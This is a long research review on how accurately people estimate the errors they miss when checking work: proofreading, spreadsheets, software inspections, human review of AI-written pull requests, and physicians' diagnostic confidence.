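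More recent work suggests that readers can slow down at a contradiction without becoming aware of it. Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023), in *Text validation*, confirmed that people read inconsistent sentences more slowly. But when asked to judge whether the sentences were consistent, people overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. They did much better when answering direct questions made from the same sentences, so they seem to have known the relevant facts.

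In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, readers who had missed a contradiction often recalled only one of the two statements, or neither, while others explained the contradiction away.

Whether a reader repaired a contradiction or never noticed it matters a great deal for theories of reading, but the two are equally bad for an editor because the error is still in the text. They might affect the reader's confidence differently, since someone who had to work to make sense of a sentence could remember the effort and flag it. Asking readers to mark every sentence they had to read twice might catch some of these cases, although none of these experiments tried it.

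### Easy errors and the hard ones that remain

A proofreader who has found a dozen obvious misspellings may feel that she is reading carefully and conclude that she has also caught the subtle errors. She would be making the same mistake as a nursing student who judged her detection rate from the glove errors.

Proofreaders search less thoroughly once they have found an easy error, an effect radiologists call "satisfaction of search". Barach (2018), in *Satisfaction of Search (SOS) impacts proofreading performance*, tracked people's eyes as they looked for typos that were easy to see ("mjaor") or hard to see ("mitsake"). After finding the easy typo, people spent less time looking at the hard one, were less likely to look back at it, and finished sooner. They were also less accurate when there were two typos than when there was one. *Eye Movements Reveal Satisfaction of Search Effects in Proofreading*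 (2019) extends the result from lists of words to paragraphs.

This is how people would behave if finding one typo had convinced them they were nearly done. But the researchers inferred satisfaction from eye movements, and people might stop early for other reasons, such as expecting only one typo per list. In ordinary writing, a typo should, if anything, make a proofreader more suspicious, because a writer who made one careless mistake has probably made others.

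The estimates that Hargis and colleagues collected count somewhat against the idea that finding easy errors inflates confidence. The average estimate barely rose, from 65% before people read the passage and circled the easy errors to 66% afterward. People seem to have arrived with a belief about how good they were at proofreading, which hardly changed after three minutes of doing it. The easy errors may still have kept the estimates from falling. Researchers could test this by varying the share of easy errors in a passage while keeping the hard ones the same, and checking whether people's estimates for the hard ones changed.

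It is also unclear how far these findings apply to professionals. Apart from the 31 older adults, the participants who gave estimates or ratings were students, and none were chosen for their proofreading experience. Software professionals have estimated the share of defects they caught, but professional proofreaders rarely appear in this research. Mouthaan and Vitello (2022), in *What impacts success in proofreading?*, found very few studies even on how basic features of a text, such as its layout, affect proofreading.

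Professionals probably catch more errors, but they may not be better at judging what they missed. Glenberg and Epstein, in *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, had students with varying amounts of coursework in physics or music theory read texts in both subjects and rate their confidence that they could answer questions about each text. The more expertise students had in a subject, the less closely their confidence tracked their results within it. But they could tell which subject they would do better in. They may have been judging their general ability in a subject instead of how well they had understood each text.

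*Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension* (Jee, Wiley and Griffin, 2006) reports that researchers have cited this result for almost twenty years as evidence that experts judge their own understanding less accurately than novices do. The result is weak evidence about professional proofreaders, because the "experts" were students and their task was to understand the texts, not to find errors in them.

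## Spreadsheet builders estimating their own chance of error

Someone who hands over a spreadsheet she built has in effect graded her own work as a pass. In earlier studies, builders rated their confidence on five- or seven-point scales, which makes it hard to say whether a 4 is too high. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked builders for the probability that they had made an error and compared their answers with the finished spreadsheets.

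The 80 participants were information systems students who had taken two courses that used spreadsheets. They read a paragraph about a company that sells slow cookers to restaurants, then built a two-year income statement from its prices, wages, rent and expected sales. Some worked alone, and the others shared a computer in groups of three.

| | Mean estimate of the chance of an error | Median estimate | Spreadsheets with an error |
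|---|---|---|---|
| 35 students working alone | 18% | 10% | 86% |
| 15 groups of three | 13% | 5% | 27% |

At least half of the students who worked alone put the chance that their spreadsheet contained an error at 10% or lower. Only five of their 35 spreadsheets were correct, so at least 13 students gave an estimate that low for a spreadsheet that was wrong. Rechecking only the spreadsheets with higher estimates would have missed all of these. Panko reports only group figures, which don't show whether the students who had made errors were less sure than the five who hadn't.

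Panko showed one class the results, then asked the students who had worked alone to raise a hand if they thought they were among the few who had got the spreadsheet right. Well over half did.

### Why the groups looked better calibrated

The groups of three underestimated their chance of error by 14 points, compared with 68 for students working alone. The gap was smaller because the groups' error rate was 59 points lower. Their average estimate of their chance of error was five points lower, so they were slightly more confident than the students working alone. This is the hard-easy effect again. The task was easier for three people together, which made their confidence look more reasonable without any sign that they knew more about their own errors.

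Working in groups greatly improved the work. Only four of the 15 groups failed, whereas about 64% (0.86³) would have failed if a group had succeeded only when at least one of its members would have succeeded alone. Presumably the members made different mistakes and caught one another's as they worked.

### Telling builders how often others fail

In a second experiment, Panko tried to reduce overconfidence by telling some students how often others had failed at the same tasks. Each of 55 students built two spreadsheets. One was the income statement with a capital purchase added, and the other was a bid to build a garden-sized wall in either lava rock or brick. Before they started, 28 of the students read that 80% of earlier students had got the income statement wrong and 40% had got the wall wrong. The other 27 did not get this base-rate warning. All the students estimated their chance of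 error before and after building each spreadsheet.

| | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Income statement: estimate before building | 40% | 60% |
| Income statement: estimate after building | 30% | 52% |
| Income statement: actually wrong | 85% | 68% |
| Wall: estimate before building | 34% | 53% |
| Wall: estimate after building | 31% | 34% |
| Wall: actually wrong | 52% | 46% |

The warning lowered confidence at the start, but by the end of the short wall task, the warned students were almost as confident as the others. The effect lasted on the income statement, where the gap between estimate and outcome was 16 points for warned students and 55 for the rest.

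The evidence that the warning improved the work is weaker. Panko emphasises that the share of students who got both spreadsheets right more than tripled, from 7% (two of 27) to 25% (seven of 28). The reported *p* of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. Neither task alone showed a significant improvement. In a later version of the paper, *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko says only that the warning reduced errors "somewhat".

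There is no strong reason to expect a warning like this to do more. It gives the builder a better idea of *p*, the chance that her work contains an error before she checks it, but it doesn't tell her where the error is. The warning can improve the spreadsheet only if she then works more carefully or checks again, and a second check helps only with errors she can recognise. Most students in earlier experiments could not handle the capital purchase. A builder who doesn't know how to enter it can reread her wrong formula repeatedly and still approve it.

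A warning might be worth giving even if it changes nothing in the spreadsheet. A builder who thinks she has a 52% chance of being wrong has more reason to ask a colleague to check her work than one who thinks the chance is 30%. Panko did not test whether the warned students would have been more willing to ask.

### How confidence grows during the work

Across both groups, the average estimated chance of error fell from 49% before building to 38% afterwards, whereas the proofreaders' estimates had hardly moved. Panko had predicted this fall, reasoning that people find and fix slips as they work and take this as proof that they are good at catching them. But fixing slips also shows builders that they make them easily, which ought to raise their estimates. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) describes a study of people solving statistical problems in which many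 of the errors they missed had aroused no suspicion. The slips that people remember fixing are therefore a poor sample of the ones they made.

Part of the overconfidence seems to come from misjudging how the chance of error grows with the number of cells. Panko also asked the students for their chance of making an error in a single cell, and the average answer was 12.5%. The model solution for the wall had 25 cells and the one for the income statement had 42. If errors in different cells are independent, the chance of at least one error would be 96.5% in the wall spreadsheet and 99.6% in the income statement. The students' own estimates for the whole spreadsheets were far lower.

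The unwarned students' results imply a real error rate of roughly 3% per cell for the wall and 4% for the income statement. So the students overestimated their chance of error in a single cell but underestimated it for a whole spreadsheet. They apparently did not see how quickly small risks add up. In another experiment that Panko describes, people trusted a long, neatly formatted spreadsheet more than a short one, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for an error. A manager who wants a realistic figure for a whole spreadsheet needs a record of how often similar spreadsheets turned out to be wrong, because he can't get one by asking builders directly or by calculating it from their estimates for single cells.

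### Experienced builders and inspectors

Experienced builders, not just students, have done badly. In 1987, Brown and Gould had nine highly experienced people build three spreadsheets each from written problems. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 63% contained errors, and everyone made at least one error. On average, they rated themselves "quite confident" of their accuracy, the fourth point on a five-point scale. The phrase is hard to read as "probably wrong", but it might mean a 70% or a 95% chance of being correct, so the size of their overconfidence is uncertain.

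Excluding errors of omission lowers the share of faulty spreadsheets from 63% to 44%. A missing cost has no cell that could look wrong, so the builder can notice it only by going back to the problem and checking what the spreadsheet should include.

Checking a finished spreadsheet is a separate skill from building one, and people are only moderately good at it. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave sixty students a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors. Working alone, with the experimenter making some effort to stop them rushing, they caught 63% of the errors. They were overconfident about how well they had done. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three and caught 83%. But no group found an error that all its members had missed when working alone, and one group missed an error that a member had already found.

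If the three members' misses had been independent, pooling their finds would have caught about 95% of the errors (1 − 0.37³). The actual share was lower, which suggests that people tend to miss the same errors. Errors differ greatly in difficulty. In a study of experienced spreadsheet developers that Panko cites, three of the 14 seeded errors were each found by fewer than 10% of the developers, and even the easiest was found by fewer than 60%. A second reviewer who agrees that a spreadsheet is correct therefore adds less assurance than the two reviewers' detection rates would suggest.

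Galletta and colleagues (1993), whose experiment Panko also reports, found that experienced spreadsheet users inspected faster than novices but caught no more errors.

### What experts can learn from

Some professions are well calibrated and others are not. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, attributed such differences to the tasks experts do rather than to the experts themselves. Panko concludes from this work that experts are well calibrated only if they get consistent, detailed feedback on their errors.

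Card games are the usual example of how feedback relates to calibration. Expert bridge players are well calibrated when they judge how likely a pair is to take the tricks it has promised. They find out the result within minutes, and serious players go over the hands afterwards. Blackjack dealers watch cards all day but have no need to study how a hand turned out. Wagenaar and Keren (1985), in *Calibration of probability assessments by professional blackjack dealers*, compared dealers with statistical experts and lay people and found that the dealers were no better calibrated than the lay people.

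Spreadsheet builders are more like the dealers. Analysts usually model problems that nobody has modelled before, as *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) points out, so they have no known answer to compare the model with. Setting all the inputs to 0 or 1 exposes some errors but can't show that the figures are right. Physicians often have a similar problem, because they may never hear how a case turned out. Teams that formally inspect software at least record what each inspection found.

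Wagenaar and Keren (1986), in *Does The Expert Know?*, distinguish predictions, which concern events, from confidence ratings, which concern whether one's own answer is correct. Researchers have often confused the two. Bridge players, weather forecasters and bookmakers are all well calibrated, but they make predictions, and they learn whether the contract failed or the rain fell without having to search for the answer. Their calibration is less reassuring for graders, because a missed error can stay in a spreadsheet for years without anyone learning that the grader's 95% confidence was misplaced.

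Comparisons between professions also can't isolate the effect of feedback, because jobs with good feedback tend to be repetitive and predictable as well. Experiments can isolate that effect. In one by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people answered 200 two-choice questions in each of 11 sessions and reviewed a personal report on their calibration after each session. Their calibration clearly improved, mostly after the first report.

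*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compared this kind of feedback with teaching, using questions about art history. Feedback on people's own accuracy reduced their overconfidence but did not improve their discrimination. Teaching people about the art improved their discrimination but made them more overconfident.

For routing, the teaching is more useful, because a manager can use a grader's record to correct for overconfidence, as the editor could with Cleo, but not for poor discrimination. If the art history result carries over to checking, teaching graders about the kinds of errors they tend to miss would make their confidence a better guide to what to recheck, even if it also made them overconfident.

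### Feedback that people don't use

Good feedback does not guarantee good calibration. Tournament chess players have a public rating that goes up or down with their results. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, a survey of 3,388 rated chess players, found that on average they put their true ability 89 points above that rating, despite nearly 19 years of tournament experience. Under the rating formula, this means they expected to score about 63% against an equally rated opponent. Within a year, only 11% of the overconfident players had reached the level they claimed, which suggests that most were not just improving faster than their ratings. The top-rated players were calibrated.

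Bridge players show a similar pattern when they predict their own results. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive players made predictions before each session and learned the actual results afterwards. Their predictions were overconfident even though they knew how good they were relative to others and remembered their past results without bias. So a grader could know that she missed a third of the seeded errors last month and still expect to do better today.

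Both studies concern overall performance, not single judgments, and hope may affect a forecast of one's own success more than a rating of one line in a spreadsheet. The studies are compatible with the claim that experts need feedback to become calibrated, but they show that feedback may not be enough.

### Whether experts know what they don't know

Yuhan Han and David Dunning quizzed experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and asked how confident they were in each answer. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *The Overconfidence Game*, the experts were less overconfident on average, but only because they got more answers right. When they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the non-experts.

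Suppose an expert and a novice are both 90% sure of every answer they get right and 80% sure of every answer they get wrong. The expert gets 90 of 100 right, so her average confidence is 89% and she looks almost perfectly calibrated. The novice gets 60 right, so his average confidence is 86% and he looks overconfident by 26 points. Yet both are equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Panko's groups of three may likewise have looked better calibrated than the students working alone because they made fewer errors.

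Other studies have found some benefit from expertise. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, asked people whether they knew various terms, some of them invented. Across 17 studies, people who knew more about a subject were modestly less likely to claim knowledge of its invented terms, while people who merely thought of themselves as experts were more likely to. In a survey described by Scroll.in, climate scientists got 86% of the climate questions right, and their confidence tracked their accuracy. Members of the public got 60% right and had particular trouble spotting false statements, though they believed they were good at it.

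Experts may also use their extra knowledge to give more precise answers instead of safer ones. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right figure. Half the questions were about the industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were narrower, and they missed the right figure about as often as the novices' ranges. In a second experiment, both experts and novices expected the experts to be much less overconfident.

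## Software inspectors estimating how many defects remain

Some of the best results from asking graders how much they caught come from software inspection, in which developers read code line by line to find defects. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, cite a review which found that inspections catch on average 57% of the defects in code and design documents. They wanted a cheap way to decide which code needed a second inspection, so they tried asking inspectors to estimate what share of the defects they had found.

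### From a stated share to a decision

After finishing, an inspector estimates what share of the defects she found. Dividing the number she found by that share gives an estimated total. If she found 15 and thinks that is 75% of them, the estimated total is 15/0.75 = 20, which leaves five undetected.

A manager can then apply one of two rules. He can require the inspection to find a minimum share of the defects, such as 80%. If an inspector worked alone, he compares her estimate of 75% with the required 80% and orders a reinspection. Or he can limit the number of defects that remain per thousand lines. If he sets the limit at five and the code has 600 lines, he can allow fewer than three defects to remain. The estimate is higher, so he again orders a reinspection.

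The method also works for a team, although only one member has to give an estimate. Suppose a colleague found three defects that the first inspector missed. The team has then found 18 of an estimated 20, or 90%, and only two remain. The code passes under both rules.

The estimated number of remaining defects is very sensitive to the share that inspectors think they have found. If an inspector finds 15 defects and estimates that this is 75% of the total, the estimate implies that five remain. If the 15 were really 60% of the total, there were 25 defects and ten remain.

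### Thirty developers at Bosch Telecom

In 1998, El Emam and colleagues tried the method with 30 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany. Ten developers attended each of three training sessions, and each session used a different module (a self-contained piece of a program) of 375 to 666 lines from the company's C code. The author of the code or a very experienced colleague had seeded the modules with typical defects. Including some real defects that the participants discovered, the three modules had 10, 8 and 11 defects.

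The developers worked alone with a checklist of 27 questions, then estimated the percentage of defects they had found. Most considered themselves experienced in C, but formal inspection was new to them. They did not see their results until the end of the session, so if experts become calibrated through feedback, as one theory holds, there was little reason to expect good estimates.

Yet the estimates of the total were good on average. The median error was zero, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 25% too low to 21% too high. The proofreaders' average estimate, by comparison, implied a total about 20% too low.

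One developer, who usually wrote software for a different platform, estimated far too high a total and claimed to have found a very small share of the defects, much smaller than the real share. Otherwise, the researchers found no sign that familiarity with C or with the kind of software affected the size or direction of the error. With 30 people, though, they could have detected only a correlation of about 0.3 or more.

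### What a median of zero can hide

The manager cares about the defects that remain, and any error in the estimated total becomes a proportionally larger error in that number. Suppose a module has ten defects and an inspector finds six, leaving four. If her estimate of the total is 25% too low, she thinks there were 7.5 defects and that 1.5 remain. If it is 21% too high, she thinks about six remain. About half the developers had errors outside this range. A quarter of them estimated totals at least 25% too low, so the share of defects they claimed to have found was at least a third larger than the real one, such as 80% when they had found 60%.

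The median is also uncertain. With 30 developers and errors this varied, the typical error among developers in general could easily be 10% in either direction.

El Emam and colleagues also asked whether the estimates would lead to good decisions. They compared them with never reinspecting, the usual practice at Bosch. The estimates almost never led to worse decisions, and they led to far better ones when the standard was strict. But never reinspecting is very easy to improve on under a strict standard. If a manager allows one defect per thousand lines, a module of 600 lines passes only if no defects remain. Almost every module then needs reinspection, so a manager who reinspected everything without asking anyone would be right almost every time.

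Inspectors could match much of the Bosch result without knowing anything about their own performance. The table shows five invented inspectors who check the same module, which has 20 defects. Each says she found 60% of the defects.

| Defects found | Real share | Stated share | Estimated to remain | Really remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 60% | 4 | 14 |
| 9 | 45% | 60% | 6 | 11 |
| 12 | 60% | 60% | 8 | 8 |
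| 15 | 75% | 60% | 10 | 5 |
| 18 | 90% | 60% | 12 | 2 |

The median error in the inspectors' estimated totals is zero, and the middle half of the errors runs from 25% too low to 25% too high, much as at Bosch. If the manager requires inspectors to find 80% of the defects, the estimates lead him to reinspect after all five inspections. He is right four times, whereas he would be right once if he never reinspected. If he requires only 40%, he never reinspects, which is the usual practice. Whatever share he requires, under this rule he decides correctly at least as often as if he never reinspected, but he can't tell from the estimates which inspections went badly.

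The other rule is a harder test. Because all five inspectors divide their defect counts by the same 60%, the one who found the most defects also appears to have left the most behind. If the manager allows fewer than ten defects to remain, he decides correctly about only one of the five, while never reinspecting would be right about three. At Bosch, the estimates rarely if ever did worse than never reinspecting under this rule either, which suggests the developers were doing more than repeating a typical figure.

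The design of the experiment may have helped them, however. A developer who assumed that a training exercise would contain about ten defects could have divided the number she found by ten to estimate the share she had found. Her estimated total would have been exactly right for the first module, 25% too high for the second and 9% too low for the third. The developers' actual estimates also tended to be too high for the second module and too low for the third, although the differences between modules were not statistically significant. The estimates varied too much for everyone to have reasoned this way, but some developers may have. In ordinary work, the number of defects can vary much more from module to module, and a developer may find many defects either because she inspected carefully or because the code is bad.

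The method also counts a trivial defect the same as one that could bring down a telephone network. An inspector whose team is behind schedule may exaggerate the share of defects she has found to get the code approved. The developers in the training sessions didn't face that temptation. El Emam and colleagues suggest holding inspectors accountable for their estimates, because accountability made software cost estimates more accurate in one study.

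### Knowing a good check from a poor one

El Emam and colleagues got the idea from Richard Selby's 1985 doctoral thesis, which compared reading code with two ways of testing it. Selby asked people to estimate what percentage of the faults they had found. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual percentage across all three techniques, and 0.79 among people who read the code.

These correlations measure discrimination rather than calibration, so the estimates could all have been too high. But people who had found more faults tended to give higher estimates, a pattern that the Bosch averages can neither confirm nor rule out. With a correlation as high as 0.79, a manager who could reinspect only a few modules would do much better to choose those with the lowest estimates than to choose at random, if the number of faults in the modules was as easy to guess as in Selby's programs.

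In a less encouraging experiment, reported in *On (Mis)Perceptions of Testing Effectiveness*, Vegas, Riofrío and colleagues (2020) taught 32 final-year computing students in Madrid one technique for reading code and two for designing tests. Each student applied each technique to a different C program with seven seeded defects. The researchers then asked which technique had detected the most defects. Of the 23 students who answered, 11 chose the wrong one. On average, the detection rate of the technique they chose was 31 percentage points lower than that of their best one.

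The students were right about half the time, and guessing among three techniques would be right about a third of the time. With so few students, the difference could be due to chance.

The question was also hard to answer for the testing techniques, because the researchers scored the tests that the students had designed, but the students ran a ready-made set and never saw how many faults their own tests would have exposed. For code reading, the students had written down the faults themselves, and their answers agreed best with the actual results for that technique, although the numbers were again too small to be sure. Vegas and colleagues suggest that people who read code can remember how many defects they found, which could also explain Selby's higher correlation for code readers.

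A replication confirmed the main findings and suggested that students judged a technique by how well they thought they had applied it (Vegas and colleagues). An inspector who follows a checklist carefully may therefore feel she has been thorough even if the checklist doesn't cover the defects that are present.

### Whether a second inspection is worth it

Companies have often skipped reinspection. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which over half of the respondents had never reinspected anything. At AT&T, some teams did not reinspect modules even when their own inspection data indicated that they should.

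In *Investigating the cost-effectiveness of reinspections in software development*, Biffl, Freimut and Laitenberger (2001) had 31 student teams inspect a requirements document, which sets out what a program should do, and then inspect it again. The second inspection brought significantly smaller benefits than the first, but it still produced a net gain for most teams under conservative assumptions about costs and benefits. The size of that gain depended heavily on the number of major defects and on the estimated benefits, so Biffl and colleagues stress the need for good ways to estimate them.

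If most reinspections are worthwhile, a manager loses little by ordering one too many. When an inspector understates the share of defects she has found, as the developer used to a different platform did, a colleague spends some hours on an unneeded reinspection. Overstating the share can let defects reach customers. The manager could allow for this by requiring a higher stated share than he needs, though he would then order more reinspections.

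An estimate of how many defects remain doesn't show how hard they are to find, so anyone using it should also ask how many a second inspection would find. Suppose four remain. If a second inspector catches 60% of them, she will find two or three. But if inspectors tend to miss the same defects, as people checking spreadsheets did, she may find only one.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

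Capture-recapture is a way to estimate the number of remaining defects without asking anyone how confident they are. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch more and see how many have marks. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

For software, two inspectors take the place of the two catches. Suppose one finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and six defects are on both lists. The second inspector found six of the first inspector's 12, which suggests that she catches about half of all defects. Her ten are then about half of the total, which must be about 20. The general formula is

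estimated total = (first inspector's finds × second inspector's finds) / shared finds.

Here, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 defects. Together the inspectors found 16 different ones (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain.

The calculation assumes that the inspectors work independently and that all defects are equally easy to find. If the code also contains five defects that neither inspector knows how to recognise, their lists don't change. The formula still gives 20, but there are 25 defects and nine remain.

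Defects that are hard but not impossible to find can also make the estimate too low. Suppose two inspectors each have a 90% chance of finding each of ten easy defects in a module, and a 10% chance of finding each of ten hard ones. On average, each inspector finds ten defects, nine of them easy. About 8.2 defects are on both lists, because both inspectors find most of the easy ones. The estimated total is 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12. Together they have found nearly 12 different defects, so the inspection looks almost complete, although about eight defects remain. Comparing notes before they finish also makes the estimate too low, because their lists overlap more than they would if the inspectors worked independently.

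Researchers have proposed versions of the formula that allow for differences between inspectors or between defects. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2000), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested several of them on data from real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates still tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. They also tried using the errors from earlier inspections to correct the estimates, but found that this had theoretical limits, which their data confirmed.

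El-Emam and Laitenberger were more optimistic about using two inspectors. They simulated inspections under 48 conditions, varying how hard the defects were, how many were hard and how capable the inspectors were. The best estimator for two inspectors was Chapman's formula, which corrects for small numbers of finds. It led to better decisions than never reinspecting, but as at Bosch, that policy is easy to improve on.

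Capture-recapture is harder to manipulate than a single inspector's stated percentage, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But it needs at least two people to inspect the same code independently, so a manager can't use it to decide which modules to reinspect if only one person inspects each module.

El Emam and colleagues did not compare the two methods on the same code, so their study doesn't show which is more accurate. They suggest combining them by starting with the inspector's percentage and adjusting it based on the overlap between the inspectors' lists. That should help most when the inspector knows something the lists don't show, for example that she didn't understand part of the code. It would help less with defects that neither inspector can recognise, because these don't affect the overlap and may not affect the inspector's confidence either.

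### Approving code written by AI

Reviewers now make similar judgments about code written by AI agents. An agent submits a proposed change, known as a pull request, and a person decides whether to merge it into the project, with approval serving as a pass verdict. Several studies from 2026 look at how people make this decision.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. One question asked what they usually do when part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in the time they have. These are the shares who chose each of the main answers:

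| Action | Code by a person | Code by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |

Only the last action is routing in the usual sense, and its increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. So when these reviewers are unsure about AI-written code, they say they are much more likely to block it than to get a second opinion. They can do either only if they notice that they are unsure, and the question doesn't cover defects in code they feel sure about.

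Reviewers also said they relied on different evidence depending on whether a person or an AI wrote the code. For code written by a person, 41% said that tests of the risky behaviour were what usually convinced them to approve, and 29% said it was their own reasoning through the critical cases. For AI-written code, 24% chose tests and 55% chose their own reasoning. The quality of that reasoning, and the reviewer's ability to tell when it has failed, therefore matter more for AI-written code.

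In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another survey, reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when the changes had passed automated tests. This held for all eight types of change, and the researchers found no evidence that it depended on code-review experience.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests on GitHub, a code-sharing site, over seven months of 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think reviewers probably got used to approving AI-written code and inspected it less closely.

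The reviewers may instead have had good reason to approve more changes. The AI agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. If fewer changes contained defects, we would expect a reviewer who was as careful as before to approve more and comment less. Even then, she might miss a larger share of the remaining defects, as people do when they search for rare targets.

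Other findings make it harder to generalise. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that human reviewers had 11.8% more rounds of discussion about AI-written code than about human-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that much of the research uses the same data set as Yu and colleagues but reaches opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and projects it includes.

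Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) are trying to help reviewers decide where to look. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, they worked with 17 practitioners, who saw trust as the most dangerous problem in reviewing AI-written code. The resulting prototype marks how risky each file and line is. Of 43 people who watched a demonstration, 52% expected it to reduce the effort of deciding what to trust. The survey did not test whether they would find more defects with it.

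None of these studies compared reviewers' confidence with the defects they missed. Rahman and colleagues call for experiments that measure both. They describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues that at least recorded wrong approvals. In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. Telling the developers that an AI or a person had written a revision had no detectable effect, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

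The closest evidence on confidence comes from a smaller task. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by AI. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition the program must meet, for example that a list is in order. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with one assertion, and about half the assertions were wrong.

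The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. If there were equal numbers of each, about 41% of the assertions they accepted would be incorrect. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly. Using these ratings to choose which verdicts to recheck would have been little better than choosing at random.

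The time programmers spent was also a poor sign of whether they had missed an error. They took an average of 97 seconds to accept an incorrect assertion and 103 seconds to accept a correct one. They took longer to correctly reject an incorrect assertion, 123 seconds on average. More experienced programmers were no more accurate.

Only 10% of the programmers who saw one incorrect assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. The assertion was meant to check a function that returns the items two lists have in common, but it could reject a correct result if an item appeared twice in the first list.

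The high error rate may not apply to current AI systems, because the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers chose how many would be wrong. The lack of any link between confidence and accuracy is more worrying for code review. The inspectors at Bosch had some basis for estimating how many defects they had missed, because they had a list of the ones they had found, whereas a programmer who accepts a single assertion has no such list.

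Some of the assertions came with an AI-written comment describing what they checked. Even accurate comments did not significantly improve the programmers' judgments. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment.

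## Physicians' confidence in their diagnoses

A physician who settles on a diagnosis and stops looking has approved her own work. Like the programmer judging a single assertion, she has no list of found errors to guide her. She can still order a test or ask a colleague before anyone acts on the diagnosis, but whether she does depends partly on how sure she is.

### Two easier cases and two harder ones

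Meyer and colleagues (2013) gave 118 general internists in the United States four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians received each case in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results, and the definitive test result. After each stage, they listed one to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Just before the definitive result, they also said what else they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion, a referral, or reference materials.

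| | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 55.3% | 5.8% |
| Mean confidence (0 to 10) | 7.2 | 6.4 |

This is an extreme case of the hard-easy effect. If a confidence rating of 7.2 means a 72% chance of being right, the physicians were overconfident by 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. These gaps are rough because the physicians weren't giving probabilities, but 6.4 hardly seems a sensible rating for diagnoses that were wrong 94% of the time.

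Physicians who were more confident asked for fewer additional tests. But they were barely less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, so they had little more reason to ask for help than when it was right. Meyer and colleagues concluded that physicians may not request extra resources "when they most need it", according to Medical Xpress' *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013).

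The physicians did ask for reference materials more often on the harder cases, so they had some sense that these were harder. But by and large they did not ask for more tests or consultations, according to CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*. The difference matters because a physician who has the wrong disease in mind will probably look up that disease, whereas a colleague might think of another one. (Pathologists make a similar choice when they decide whether to get a second opinion on a biopsy.)

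The study had only two harder cases, and almost everyone got them wrong. Two other hard cases might have produced quite different confidence ratings.

### Knowing when to ask for help

Friedman and colleagues (2005) asked 72 senior medical students, 72 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty internists to diagnose nine difficult cases each, drawn from a set of 36. The cases often left out the biopsy or scan that would have revealed the diagnosis. The researchers measured confidence by asking participants how likely they were to seek further help with the case (*You think the diagnosis is correct*, Today's Hospitalist, 2005). They called an answer "aligned" if the person was confident and right, or unsure and wrong.

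The last column of the table shows how often someone would be aligned if she asked for help every time. The students' accuracy is calculated from the overall figure of 40%.

| | Correct diagnoses | Aligned | Aligned by always asking for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | about 26% | 78% | about 74% |
| Residents | 44% | 63% | 56% |
| Faculty | 50% | 64% | 50% |

The students look best mostly because they were usually wrong and knew the cases were too hard for them. They did only about four points better than someone who always asked for help would have, while the faculty did 14 points better.

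The published percentages also allow a rough reconstruction of what happened in every 100 cases that the faculty diagnosed:

| | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Would not seek help | 27 | 13 |
| Would seek help | 23 | 37 |

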